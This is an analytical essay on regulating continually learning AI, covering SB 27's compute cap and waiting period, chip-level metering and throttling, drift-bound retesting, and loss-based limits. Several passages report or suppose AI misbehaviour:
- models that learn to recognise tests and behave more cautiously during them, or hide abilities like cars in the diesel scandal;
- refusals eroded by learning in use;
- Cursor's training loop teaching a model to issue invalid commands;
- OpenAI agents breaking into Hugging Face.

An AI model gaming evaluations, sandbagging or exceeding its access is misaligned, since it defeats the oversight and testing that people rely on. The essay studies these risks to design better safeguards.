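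KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package from the same day as SB 27 that includes a stricter proposal, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists an OpenAI employee among SB 27's supporters and says another commentator had mixed feelings about capping a share of computation. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have worried more about officials applying it badly or too aggressively.

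### What the bill's supporters want changed

Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 could gain a year or so, though they call that quite optimistic. Their main objection is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with a smaller model. They think methods are probably already improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months. They want the legislature to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models.

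How serious this objection is depends on the size of the older model and how fast methods improve. Suppose the best model that has completed a nine-month wait took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. To match it with 10²⁵, a developer would need methods ten times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, this would take about two years, and the exemption would not matter much at first. The objection is stronger if methods improve much faster, as they may when AI does more of the research. A developer might also train the small model on the large one's answers, which can pass on much of the large model's ability with far less computation.

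The exemption would also cover the imaginary model, because its original training took 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the threshold. If later updates counted towards the total, the five-hour cycles would take it over the threshold after nearly three years. Until then, its developer could use it for research as freely as before, however much it had learned.

The second worry is that the law will take effect too late and be too weak. One member of the group, Daniel, thinks there is an even chance that an AI better than human AI researchers will arrive by May 2027, a month after the limits are due to start. The others expect it later that year. The legislature could also choose weak numbers where the law leaves them blank.

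Enforcement also looks weak. For the first 18 months, no independent party would have to check the computation figures, and the regulator could not audit them. Companies could choose how to measure their computation, within limits. Only the attorney general could bring a case. The maximum fine per violation per day would be the greater of $1 million and a percentage of worldwide revenue, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

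Lifland and colleagues also expect some research to move elsewhere. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the startup's computation would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then get the results. This is a drawback of letting the public use a model before its maker can use it for research, since the public includes other AI companies.

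### What a waiting period does to a model that keeps changing

A waiting period seems much harder to apply to a model whose weights change several times a day than to one with a release date. Lifland and colleagues consider SB 27's definition good but somewhat vague, and the vagueness would cause the most trouble with a continually learning model.

A developer might update a model above the threshold every five hours. If each update restarts the waiting period, the version in use is never more than five hours old, so even a one-day wait would keep the model out of research permanently.

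The developer can easily get around this by freezing a copy each day and setting it aside. Under a 90-day wait, its researchers would have a newly eligible copy every day after the first three months, always 90 days behind the version customers use. This seems consistent with the bill as Lifland and colleagues describe it, since the frozen copy's weights have not changed. A regulator could still refuse to allow it by treating the copy and the live version as one model, so the law would need to settle whether they are.

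If frozen copies qualify, continual learning helps the developer a little. A company that finishes a new model every three months and has to wait nine months before using it does its research with a model between nine and twelve months old. A company that freezes a copy of its continually learning model every day can always use one that is just over nine months old. It still can't use anything newer, so the waiting period would still work.

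However, a strict waiting period would restart whenever a model's weights changed. If researchers found a dangerous fault in a model that had just completed a nine-month wait, they would lose use of the model for another nine months if they corrected it by changing the weights. They might be tempted to leave the fault alone or mask it with written instructions.

#### Exempting small updates

The obvious remedy, exempting minor updates from restarting the waiting period, would let developers do a large amount of training in small steps. Suppose the law exempted any update below 10²¹ FLOP. Each five-hour cycle of the size estimated earlier, about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would qualify. In 90 days a developer could run 432 of them, a total of 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, without restarting the waiting period. That is almost four times as much as MIRI's draft treaty would allow for all further training of an existing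 model.

Regulators could add up the compute used for the updates and restart the waiting period when the total reached a limit. With a limit of 10²³ FLOP, it would restart about every 23 days, so the live model could never complete a 60-day wait. It could complete a 14-day wait, and the developer could then use it for research for about nine days out of every 23. The model would keep learning during those days, and none of that learning would have gone through a wait. Regulators could instead restart the waiting period when tests show that the model has become noticeably more capable, but that rule would regulate ability rather than compute and would need good tests.

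Anthropic's pledge has a similar gap. It applies to models that advance the frontier, but a few hundred five-hour updates might together do so noticeably even if no single update does. This is hypothetical for now, since Anthropic says it leaves released models unchanged.

#### Learning during the wait

SB 27 lets the developer keep training a model during the waiting period. Training an ordinary model is clearly different from using it for research, but the difference is much less clear when a model writes its own training examples, as in Google's sleep framework. The developer is then training the model, which the bill allows, but also using the model's output to make AI more capable.

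Lifland and colleagues describe the ban on using output as covering improvements to the design of frontier AI or to its training process. A batch of practice questions is arguably neither. If so, a model could spend the whole waiting period improving its own weights, restrained only by the research compute cap. The cap might not restrain it much, since this kind of training can take very little computation. Measuring the wait from the last change would still keep the improved version out of other research, but it would not stop the model from improving.

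#### Notes that never touch the clock

External memory lets a model keep learning without triggering a new waiting period. Once a frozen model has completed its wait, it can keep notes on its research without changing its weights. After a year it might be working from a large collection of failed experiments, useful code and advice to itself, but legally it would still be the same model that qualified a year earlier.

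The waiting period does restrict the use of some notes that come from elsewhere. If the newest model wrote advice on training methods and an older, eligible model followed it, the company would be using the newest model's output to improve frontier AI, which SB 27 forbids if the improvement is material. An inspector would need to know where each note came from. A log like the one in Anthropic's memory system would help, but it can't show whether an employee read the newest model's advice and retyped it.

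An old model's own notes are harder to object to, but they may also be less useful, since the older model in the Pokémon experiment was much worse at choosing what to write down. If the same is true in research, keeping researchers on older weights also limits how much their AI can learn from its notes. That limit would be weak if people helped choose what the model kept. The research compute cap would still count the computation used to read and write the notes, but a small collection of good notes would use little of the allowance.

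## The case for limits built into the chip

Under SB 27, companies could largely choose how to measure their own computation, and for the first 18 months nobody independent would have to check the figures. MIRI's treaty would depend on inspectors. If the chip itself counted and limited its computation, a regulator would need fewer inspectors and have to trust the company less.

People who favour this approach want the limit to sit below any software that the operator or the AI can change. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on Yoshua Bengio's website says there should be no technically viable way to bypass the limit, even by tampering with the chip, without permanently disabling the chip. It also says officials should be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) add a reason specific to AI agents.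 An agent is useful only if it can run programs and change files, and the software meant to restrain it often runs on the same machine. They compare the agent to an insider threat, someone who uses legitimate access to do damage.

Phones already use the basic technology. As Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human*, many phones accept only approved operating systems, and their owners can lock them remotely if they are stolen. Both features use secret cryptographic keys inside the phone's hardware, and AI chips can hold such keys too.

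### Metering and licences

A metered chip would work like a prepaid electricity meter. It holds an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip runs. To get more, the owner sends the regulator a random number generated by the chip. The regulator returns a licence containing that number and a new allowance, signed with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its circuits and adds the allowance. Because the number is new each time, nobody can use the same licence twice.

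*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that would spread thousands of small metering blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry the chip needs to work. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In a gentler scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence would keep running at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the hypothetical five-hour training cycle would take about three weeks.

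The chip can enforce these limits without a network connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026) separates the slow process in which people decide on the next licence from the fast one in which the chip counts its work. It also gives the chip a fixed maximum that no licence can exceed.

Suppose a regulator allowed each of the 125 chips in the imaginary training cycle 10²⁰ FLOP. The chips would use up this allowance in just under three days, after about 14 cycles, and the regulator could test the model before renewing the licence. The meter would also count the computation a model spends on its own notes, which MIRI's training limits leave out. But a simple meter can't distinguish that computation from work for customers, so a regulator who used the meter to slow the learning would also slow the service.

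A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would track what the computation was for. It seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which monitors every instruction and data transfer. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain how it could count training computation. Each intermediate result carries a digital receipt for the computation that produced it, and the receipts lead back to the random numbers from which the model's training began. Every five-hour update would therefore add to the same model's total, which would settle the question that MIRI's draft leaves open.

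*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guarantee processor could block any operation that would take a model over its limit. It could also require tests at regular intervals during training, and stop further training if the developer skipped a test or the model did badly on it. For a system that keeps learning, regular tests would be much more suitable than a single test before release. The rules could also expire, so that an operator could not avoid a stricter version by never installing it.

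### Limits on which chips can connect

A chip could limit the size of a training job by storing a list of the other chips it may connect to, checking their identities using their secret keys, and refusing all others. If these lists divided chips into closed groups of 64, no job could use more than 64 chips at full speed.

A less strict version would allow slow connections outside the group. Ansari describes a proposal to hold them below 1 gigabyte per second. When many chips train copies of the same model, they have to share the weight changes each has calculated. For a model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 60 gigabytes, which would take a minute to send at that speed. Ordinary training repeats this exchange at every step, so it would become extremely slow.

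Newer training methods exchange much less data. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, and they now doubt the long-term value of connection limits. They would use such limits only alongside mechanisms that count total computation.

These limits have even less effect on a system that learns in small steps. 64 chips could complete the hypothetical five-hour cycle in just under ten hours, and a model may need only one chip to edit its own weights.

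### Throttling a chip while it runs

Throttling slows a running chip by taking away some of its resources. Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, published detailed designs for this in July 2026. They wanted an alternative to a kill switch, which would stop every job on the chip, including harmless ones.

The researchers tested the designs in a simulator that imitated NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, using workloads from three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They reduced one resource at a time, down to an eighth of its normal level, and measured how much the calculations slowed.

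The four controls chosen from ten candidates are all in the chip's memory system. Three affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. One reduces its size, another lengthens the delay before it returns data, and the third lowers the rate at which it sends data. The fourth control restricts how much of its own small, fast memory each processing core can use at once.

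| Control, at its strongest setting | Performance lost when reading a prompt | Performance lost when generating text | Added flip-flops | Cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not given |
| Cache output rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Access to core memory | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and 10,000 of them are negligible on a chip with billions of transistors. The chip also slows down almost at once. At the A100's 1,410 million cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error. Cutting the cache size takes longest to have an effect because data already in the disabled part remain usable until the calculation moves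 on to other data.

Reading a prompt and generating text respond to different hardware limits because they use memory differently. A model reads thousands of prompt tokens together, so the chip can use each block of weights many times. The chip has plenty of other calculations to do while it waits for data, so a longer delay hardly matters. But it needs a cache large enough to hold the data it reuses. Otherwise, it has to fetch the same data repeatedly from slower memory.

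The model generates text one token at a time for each user. The chip does little work with each weight before it needs the next, so if the next weight takes longer to arrive, the chip has too few other calculations to do while it waits. It also reuses so little cached data that a smaller cache makes almost no difference.

A service that handles many users at once falls between the two, and the most effective control changes at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens per batch. Whoever throttles a chip therefore needs to know what kind of work it is doing, or use several controls together. Some combinations add little because one control already delays the work that the other would slow. Others, such as a smaller cache with slower main memory, have more effect than their separate results would suggest.

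Ma and Forzani tested the controls on six programs for scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. All but one slowed far less than the language models. The exception was a physics simulation that relies on core memory. However, switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything.

The study simulated only workloads from running a model, not from training one. Training also involves a forward pass over many tokens, so the controls that slow prompt reading would probably slow that part, but the study didn't simulate the backward pass or the weight update. If training speed did fall by 80%, a five-hour cycle would take 25 hours. The study is better evidence that throttling would slow learning through notes, since a model reads its notes as part of a prompt and writes them as ordinary text.

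The design assumes that nobody can alter the chip and that no software can reach its controls. It also assumes that something else detects the threat and sends a signal the chip can verify. Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers. Even if these assumptions hold, a slower system may not be safer.

The control on core memory has been simulated, and one of the co-authors, Malek (2026), also designed it in code that engineers use to specify a circuit, in her undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*.

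### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. The ones that are ready now are mostly ways of watching chips or controlling who gets them, and none is a limit built into the chip.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registries, cluster limits imposed by the data centre |
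| Needs research | Metering on the chip, off-switches, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Connection limits on the chip, training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

The Princeton designs came out three months later. By Ansari's criteria, they probably belong with the mechanisms that need research, because they are plausible but nobody has made a working chip with them.

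Ansari relies on an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that on-chip limits would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years for enough chips to have them. If the work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have the limits between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because governments can demand new features most easily while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that concentration may last only until some time between 2032 and 2036. The AI Futures Project forecast that AI would outdo human AI researchers in 2027, four years before even the early date.

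Licensing could arrive sooner through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues report an estimate that existing chips could have firmware licensing within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low, so it would fail the first condition in the *flex HEGs memo*. It might still be useful for limiting companies that would rather comply than risk getting caught.

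The US Congress is considering a narrower requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would require exported AI chips to have, within a year of its becoming law, a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Periodic inspections would count as one, so the law might not lead to any new feature on the chip.

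The industry disagrees about whether the stricter options are practical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the US chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence bill.

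The Chip Security Act concerns a chip's location, which can't be used to tell whether the model on the chip is learning. The act could still help indirectly, because a chip that proves its location by signing messages already has some of the security features that a licence would need.

### Telling learning from ordinary use

To limit learning without slowing everything else, a chip would have to detect when a model is training. It could do this by detecting the backward pass and weight updates, which don't happen when a model is only being run.

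Training and running a model both leave traces in the chip's power use, as Gargiulo and Kulp found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Weight updates were the easiest to recognise.

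Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training without extra equipment. They used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across nine chip models, they identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a company with 100,000 chips serving customers would see about 3,000 false alarms at a time, far too many for chips to throttle themselves whenever they detected training.

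Neither method imposes a limit, and both need to be protected from tampering by the operator. Rahman and Tajdari's readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a regulator could rely on them only if the hardware guaranteed that they were genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that current chips provide little such evidence. A guarantee processor could in principle recognise training and stop it, but Ansari found that nobody had made one.

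Even a perfect training detector would miss a model learning from its own notes, because the chip performs the same kind of forward pass whether the model is reading a customer's question or advice it wrote to itself last month.

Some research designs, such as Google's Titans, update part of a model's memory while it is in use. A detector built to distinguish training from use might then have to classify nearly everything such a model does as training. Ansari expects that distinction to become less reliable as a basis for rules, and found almost no work on hardware limits for models in use.

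Another approach is to make chips on which the weights can't change. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a chip that can run models but not train them, with write-once memory for the weights. The chip, which does not exist yet, is meant to stop thieves from copying the weights. The company Taalas already makes chips that each contain one particular model, for commercial reasons. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that these chips generate about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as an ordinary AI chip. The built-in weights stay fixed, but the model could also read and write notes about ten times as fast.

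### Cost, control and old chips

Chip makers would have to pay for features that most customers don't want. The circuits look cheap, judging by Petrie's metering blocks and the Princeton controls. A guarantee processor could cost more because all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through it. Ansari says nobody has established how much that would slow the chip.

Supporters would use public money and trade rules to offset the cost of building in limits. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommends that the government fund the research and exempt chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. A chip maker could then sell more abroad by adding those features. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering and suggests subsidised trials in public services such as national health systems.

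Central control is a more serious objection. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences could stop every chip that needs one, by mistake or to pressure another country. Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable, especially since a few countries, mainly the United States, would hold most of the power.

Aguirre proposes requiring signatures from several governing bodies, so that none could issue a licence alone. This also makes it easier for one of them to block a renewal. If the chips stop when their licences expire, a diplomatic quarrel could shut down hospitals' AI systems along with everyone else's. Longer licences would reduce that danger but also give a learning system more time between checks. Throttling would make mistakes less harmful, because a mistaken signal would slow the chip without stopping it.

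A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of metering blocks, but it is also a single point of failure, because one flaw in it could undermine the whole limit. Spreading metering blocks across the chip provides backups but leaves each block more exposed.

Ansari thinks perfect protection is the wrong goal. For companies, evading the limit only has to cost more than complying with it. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari considers interference during design or manufacture a greater danger, because it could affect every chip in a production run. Against governments, he would accept hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. This standard is more realistic than the one in the *flex HEGs memo*, but someone would still have to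 inspect the chips.

Chips that companies already own would lack these features. Firmware updates could add licensing to some of them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest fitting others with secure modules. Old chips would also provide a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If the total doubled every year, chips made before the requirement would provide only a sixteenth of it after four years.

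This is reassuring for controlling the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of the newest chips. It is much less reassuring for continual learning, because a company could keep running the hypothetical five-hour cycle on 125 old chips for as long as they lasted.

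## The case for regulating changes and capabilities instead of compute

A company could keep updating a model on 125 old chips without breaking most limits on compute, but it would have little reason to unless the updates changed what the model does. Testers can measure that change directly, so a regulator could limit how much a model changes, or how capable it becomes, regardless of how much computation went into it.

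### Rules written for a finished product

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on leading AI developers, both use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that this will work badly once models learn from their users. He points out that training compute is only a proxy for ability, and that developers measure it before anyone has used the model. If a pharmaceutical company works with the model for a year, the model may pick up dangerous knowledge of biology that no earlier audit could have found. Each customer could end up with a different model, which he thinks could be "the nail in the coffin of model-based approaches to regulation".

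Continual learning may not give every user a separate model. Patel explains in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a set of weights is cheap to run only when many requests use it at once, more than 2,400 for DeepSeek-V3. One person with private weights might need over 100 times as much computation per answer. Large organisations could afford their own versions, but most people would probably share one model, personalised with notes or a small set of extra weights. Regulators could plausibly examine a few thousand corporate versions, but not a billion personal ones.

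Continual learning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully prevents its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate while using it. The agent caused the change but had the least chance of noticing it. At present, the companies that control how a model develops also understand it best. If customers can change a model permanently, rules aimed at its developer become less effective, especially when the learning happens on a customer's own server, where the developer can't log and test versions as it can on its own systems.

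### Why a safety test expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who complain about a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so it learns to give in. It may even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and answer those more cautiously. None of this requires an attacker. What a model has learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so later learning can overwrite it.

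The test report would still accurately describe the model the testers examined, but nobody would be using that model any more. The Oxford examples are hypothetical, but at Cursor a live training loop did teach a model to issue invalid commands.

Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections. If a model changes every five hours, a quarterly inspection would examine one version in 432. Whether that is often enough depends on how fast the model learns. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. A system that improved this fast by learning in use could handle tasks 21% longer after a month, or 78% longer by the next quarterly inspection. No public evidence shows a released system learning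 that fast by itself, but the figures suggest quarterly inspections might be too rare.

Patel also thinks it is unwise to settle on a safety regime now, since nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. He expects continual learning to change companies' incentives. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it in June. If models learned mainly from customers, a company would lose four months of learning during a delay like that, so long tests before release would set companies back much more than they do now.

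Wilf-Townsend is also unsure whether continual learning will arrive or cause harm, but he wants lawmakers to consider it now because predictions that AI will never get that good have been unreliable so far. Patel's argument is strong against a treaty that fixes one limit for decades, but weaker against a law like SB 27, which would let a state office revise the limits every quarter.

### A warning from February 2025

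Researchers were criticising compute thresholds before continual learning became the main worry. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major AI rule assumed that larger pretraining runs drove progress. There were signs that this was ending. Several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and leading models already used around 15 trillion tokens of text, out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion. Companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. If progress came from these models, regulators who focused on the largest training runs would miss it. Caputo recommended more transparency, and monitoring of data, inference compute and new methods.

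This has turned out to be partly right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds from figures the company published in November 2026 that GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, so any slowdown was temporary.

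The warning about thresholds has held up better. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53. McCandlish said that relying on it alone left the rules unable to cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as compute. The strongest critics would drop the compute threshold.

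### New tests after a measured change

One alternative is to repeat the safety tests whenever a model has changed enough. The Oxford group calls the permitted amount of change a drift bound. It doesn't say how to measure drift, but a common way to compare two language models would be

drift = average over test prompts of KL(tested model, current model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible answers to a prompt. It is zero when they match and grows as they differ more. Measuring how far the weights have moved would be less useful, because a small, targeted change can remove a model's refusals.

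Each new version has to be compared with the version that passed the full tests. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when it passes those tests, and each five-hour update lowers that rate by 0.01 percentage points. No practical test could detect the change from one version to the next. After 90 days, however, the rate would have fallen to 93.7%, and a test with 1,000 requests would show the difference clearly.

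Some tests are quick enough to run on every update, as Cursor already does to catch serious declines. Others require experts to spend days trying to get the model's help with a biological weapon, so a regulator would have to save them for when the drift reached its limit. This seems workable, but the prompts used to measure drift have to cover the abilities that matter. If none of them concerns biology, the model could learn a lot of biology while its measured drift stayed low.

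The Oxford group also worries that a model tested frequently would learn from the tests how to pass them. Testers could avoid most of this by testing a separate copy and keeping the questions out of the training data. These steps would not help if the model had already learned from ordinary use what a test looks like.

A drift bound can cover external memory too, provided the testers load the system's current notes. If they tested only the model, they would measure no drift, however much it had written down. Notes are also easier to repair than weights, since a developer can delete a harmful file. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, so the developer might have to restore an earlier version and lose everything the model had learned since. The Oxford group would require detailed logs of what a model learned, which would at least help the developer decide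 how far back to go.

The group hopes that researchers will eventually be able to look inside the model instead. If they knew, for example, which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Present methods describe a model that isn't changing, and researchers have no mature way to track its features as it learns. Developers could also keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Google's sleep framework does this in a limited way by training only newly added weights during consolidation, but the old weights could still produce different behaviour in combination with the new ones.

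### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device regulation already provides for software that changes after approval. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again, but anything outside the plan still needs new permission.

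For example, a company might sell software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. If an update failed this test, the company would keep the old version.

A plan for a coding assistant that updates every five hours could work similarly. It might allow training on edits that programmers kept, forbid training on sessions about breaking into computers, and require every version to pass a set of automatic tests. The regulator would review the plan once instead of reviewing 432 updates a quarter. This is close to one of Wilf-Townsend's suggestions, to regulate how developers let their models change.

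Medical software is easier to regulate this way because it has a stated purpose. A tumour detector that retrains on more scans is unlikely to learn chemistry, but a general-purpose model can learn almost anything its users discuss. Even training that follows a company's procedure can produce behaviour that nobody planned, as Cursor's invalid commands showed. A plan for a general-purpose model would therefore have to limit the results of an update as well as the method, and the regulator would again have to rely on tests. This approach would also require a licensing authority. The FDA can excuse a company from asking permission only because the law already requires it, and no US agency has that power over general-purpose AI.

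### Limits on measured capability

A capability trigger imposes a duty when a system reaches a certain level of ability. For instance, if a coding assistant passed a set score on a hacking test, its developer might have to stop updating it until experts had examined it. The same duty would apply whether the ability came from a five-hour update, a folder of notes or a huge training run.

Under the EU's AI Act, as Caputo explains, a general-purpose model already faces the strictest duties if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it does. Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. But Caputo expected the compute figure to matter most in practice, because the EU's AI Office has limited resources and needs some way to decide which models to examine. Continual learning makes that choice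 harder, since a small model might need testing again long after the office first dismissed it.

*Beyond Compute*, a 2025 conference paper by Watson, proposes a score with thirteen weighted parts. Training compute counts for 7%, inference compute for 9%, and autonomy and unexpected abilities for 11% each. Assessors would rate each part, for example from 0 to 10, and add up the weighted results.

A total like this is a poor trigger for regulating a system that learns. If a model's autonomy rating jumped from 2 to 10 and nothing else changed, its total would rise by only 0.88 points on a 10-point scale. The score also includes how well a model's goals match human values, so a high total could mean that a model is dangerous or that it is well behaved. Separate limits for hacking, biology and autonomous work would be easier to interpret.

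### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a much simpler measure, which was to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

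The yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigns to each token before seeing it. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln(probability given to each actual token)

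Researchers also call this number the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's results, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposes that each company commit not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough.

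A limit on loss has an advantage over a compute ceiling, which has to be lowered as methods improve. The loss limit can stay the same because it applies to the result of pretraining, however efficient the method was.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text rather than how far it surpasses people, so somebody would have to decide which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If that is still true, a company can't know in advance whether the next loss limit is low enough to be dangerous.

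Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan publishes Anthropic's loss figures, offers to work on shared measures, and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, because loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

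Companies could also game the measure. Mowshowitz notes that scores vary with the data and with how a model divides text into tokens, so a developer would have some choice in what to report. A developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and call the rest something else. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that companies would use the delay to find better ways to train models and would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Cursor's invalid commands came from reinforcement learning.

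For systems that keep learning, the objection about reinforcement learning seems decisive. Cursor's loop could run for years without changing the pretraining loss, which describes the model before the loop began. Measuring the updated model again would not help much, because a model can learn to write better code without getting better at predicting ordinary text, and may even get worse at it. Notes the system keeps don't affect the score unless the tester includes them. A perplexity limit would therefore mainly restrain the pretraining of a successor, as a compute ceiling does.

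Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, suggests also tracking the development process: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computation. Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic would check the figures. These measures would still be useful if the models changed every day, but the third is a measure of compute.

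### Why supporters of caps still prefer compute

MIRI chose a compute ceiling because people can test a capability only after a system has it. By then a company may already be using the system, and someone may have stolen its weights.

This argument is strongest for a large training run, which can produce a model far more capable than the one before. It is weaker when each update changes a model only slightly, because testers who examine every version before release should usually catch a dangerous ability soon after it appears. They couldn't do this with a system that changes its weights while people are using it, because there would be no version to test first.

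A model may also do worse on a test than it could, because it has learned to be cautious around testers or because its aims have changed. Watson compares this to the diesel emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during inspections. A capability limit would then reward the behaviour that testers most need to detect, since a model that hid its abilities could keep learning. Doing badly on tests would not help a model stay under a compute limit.

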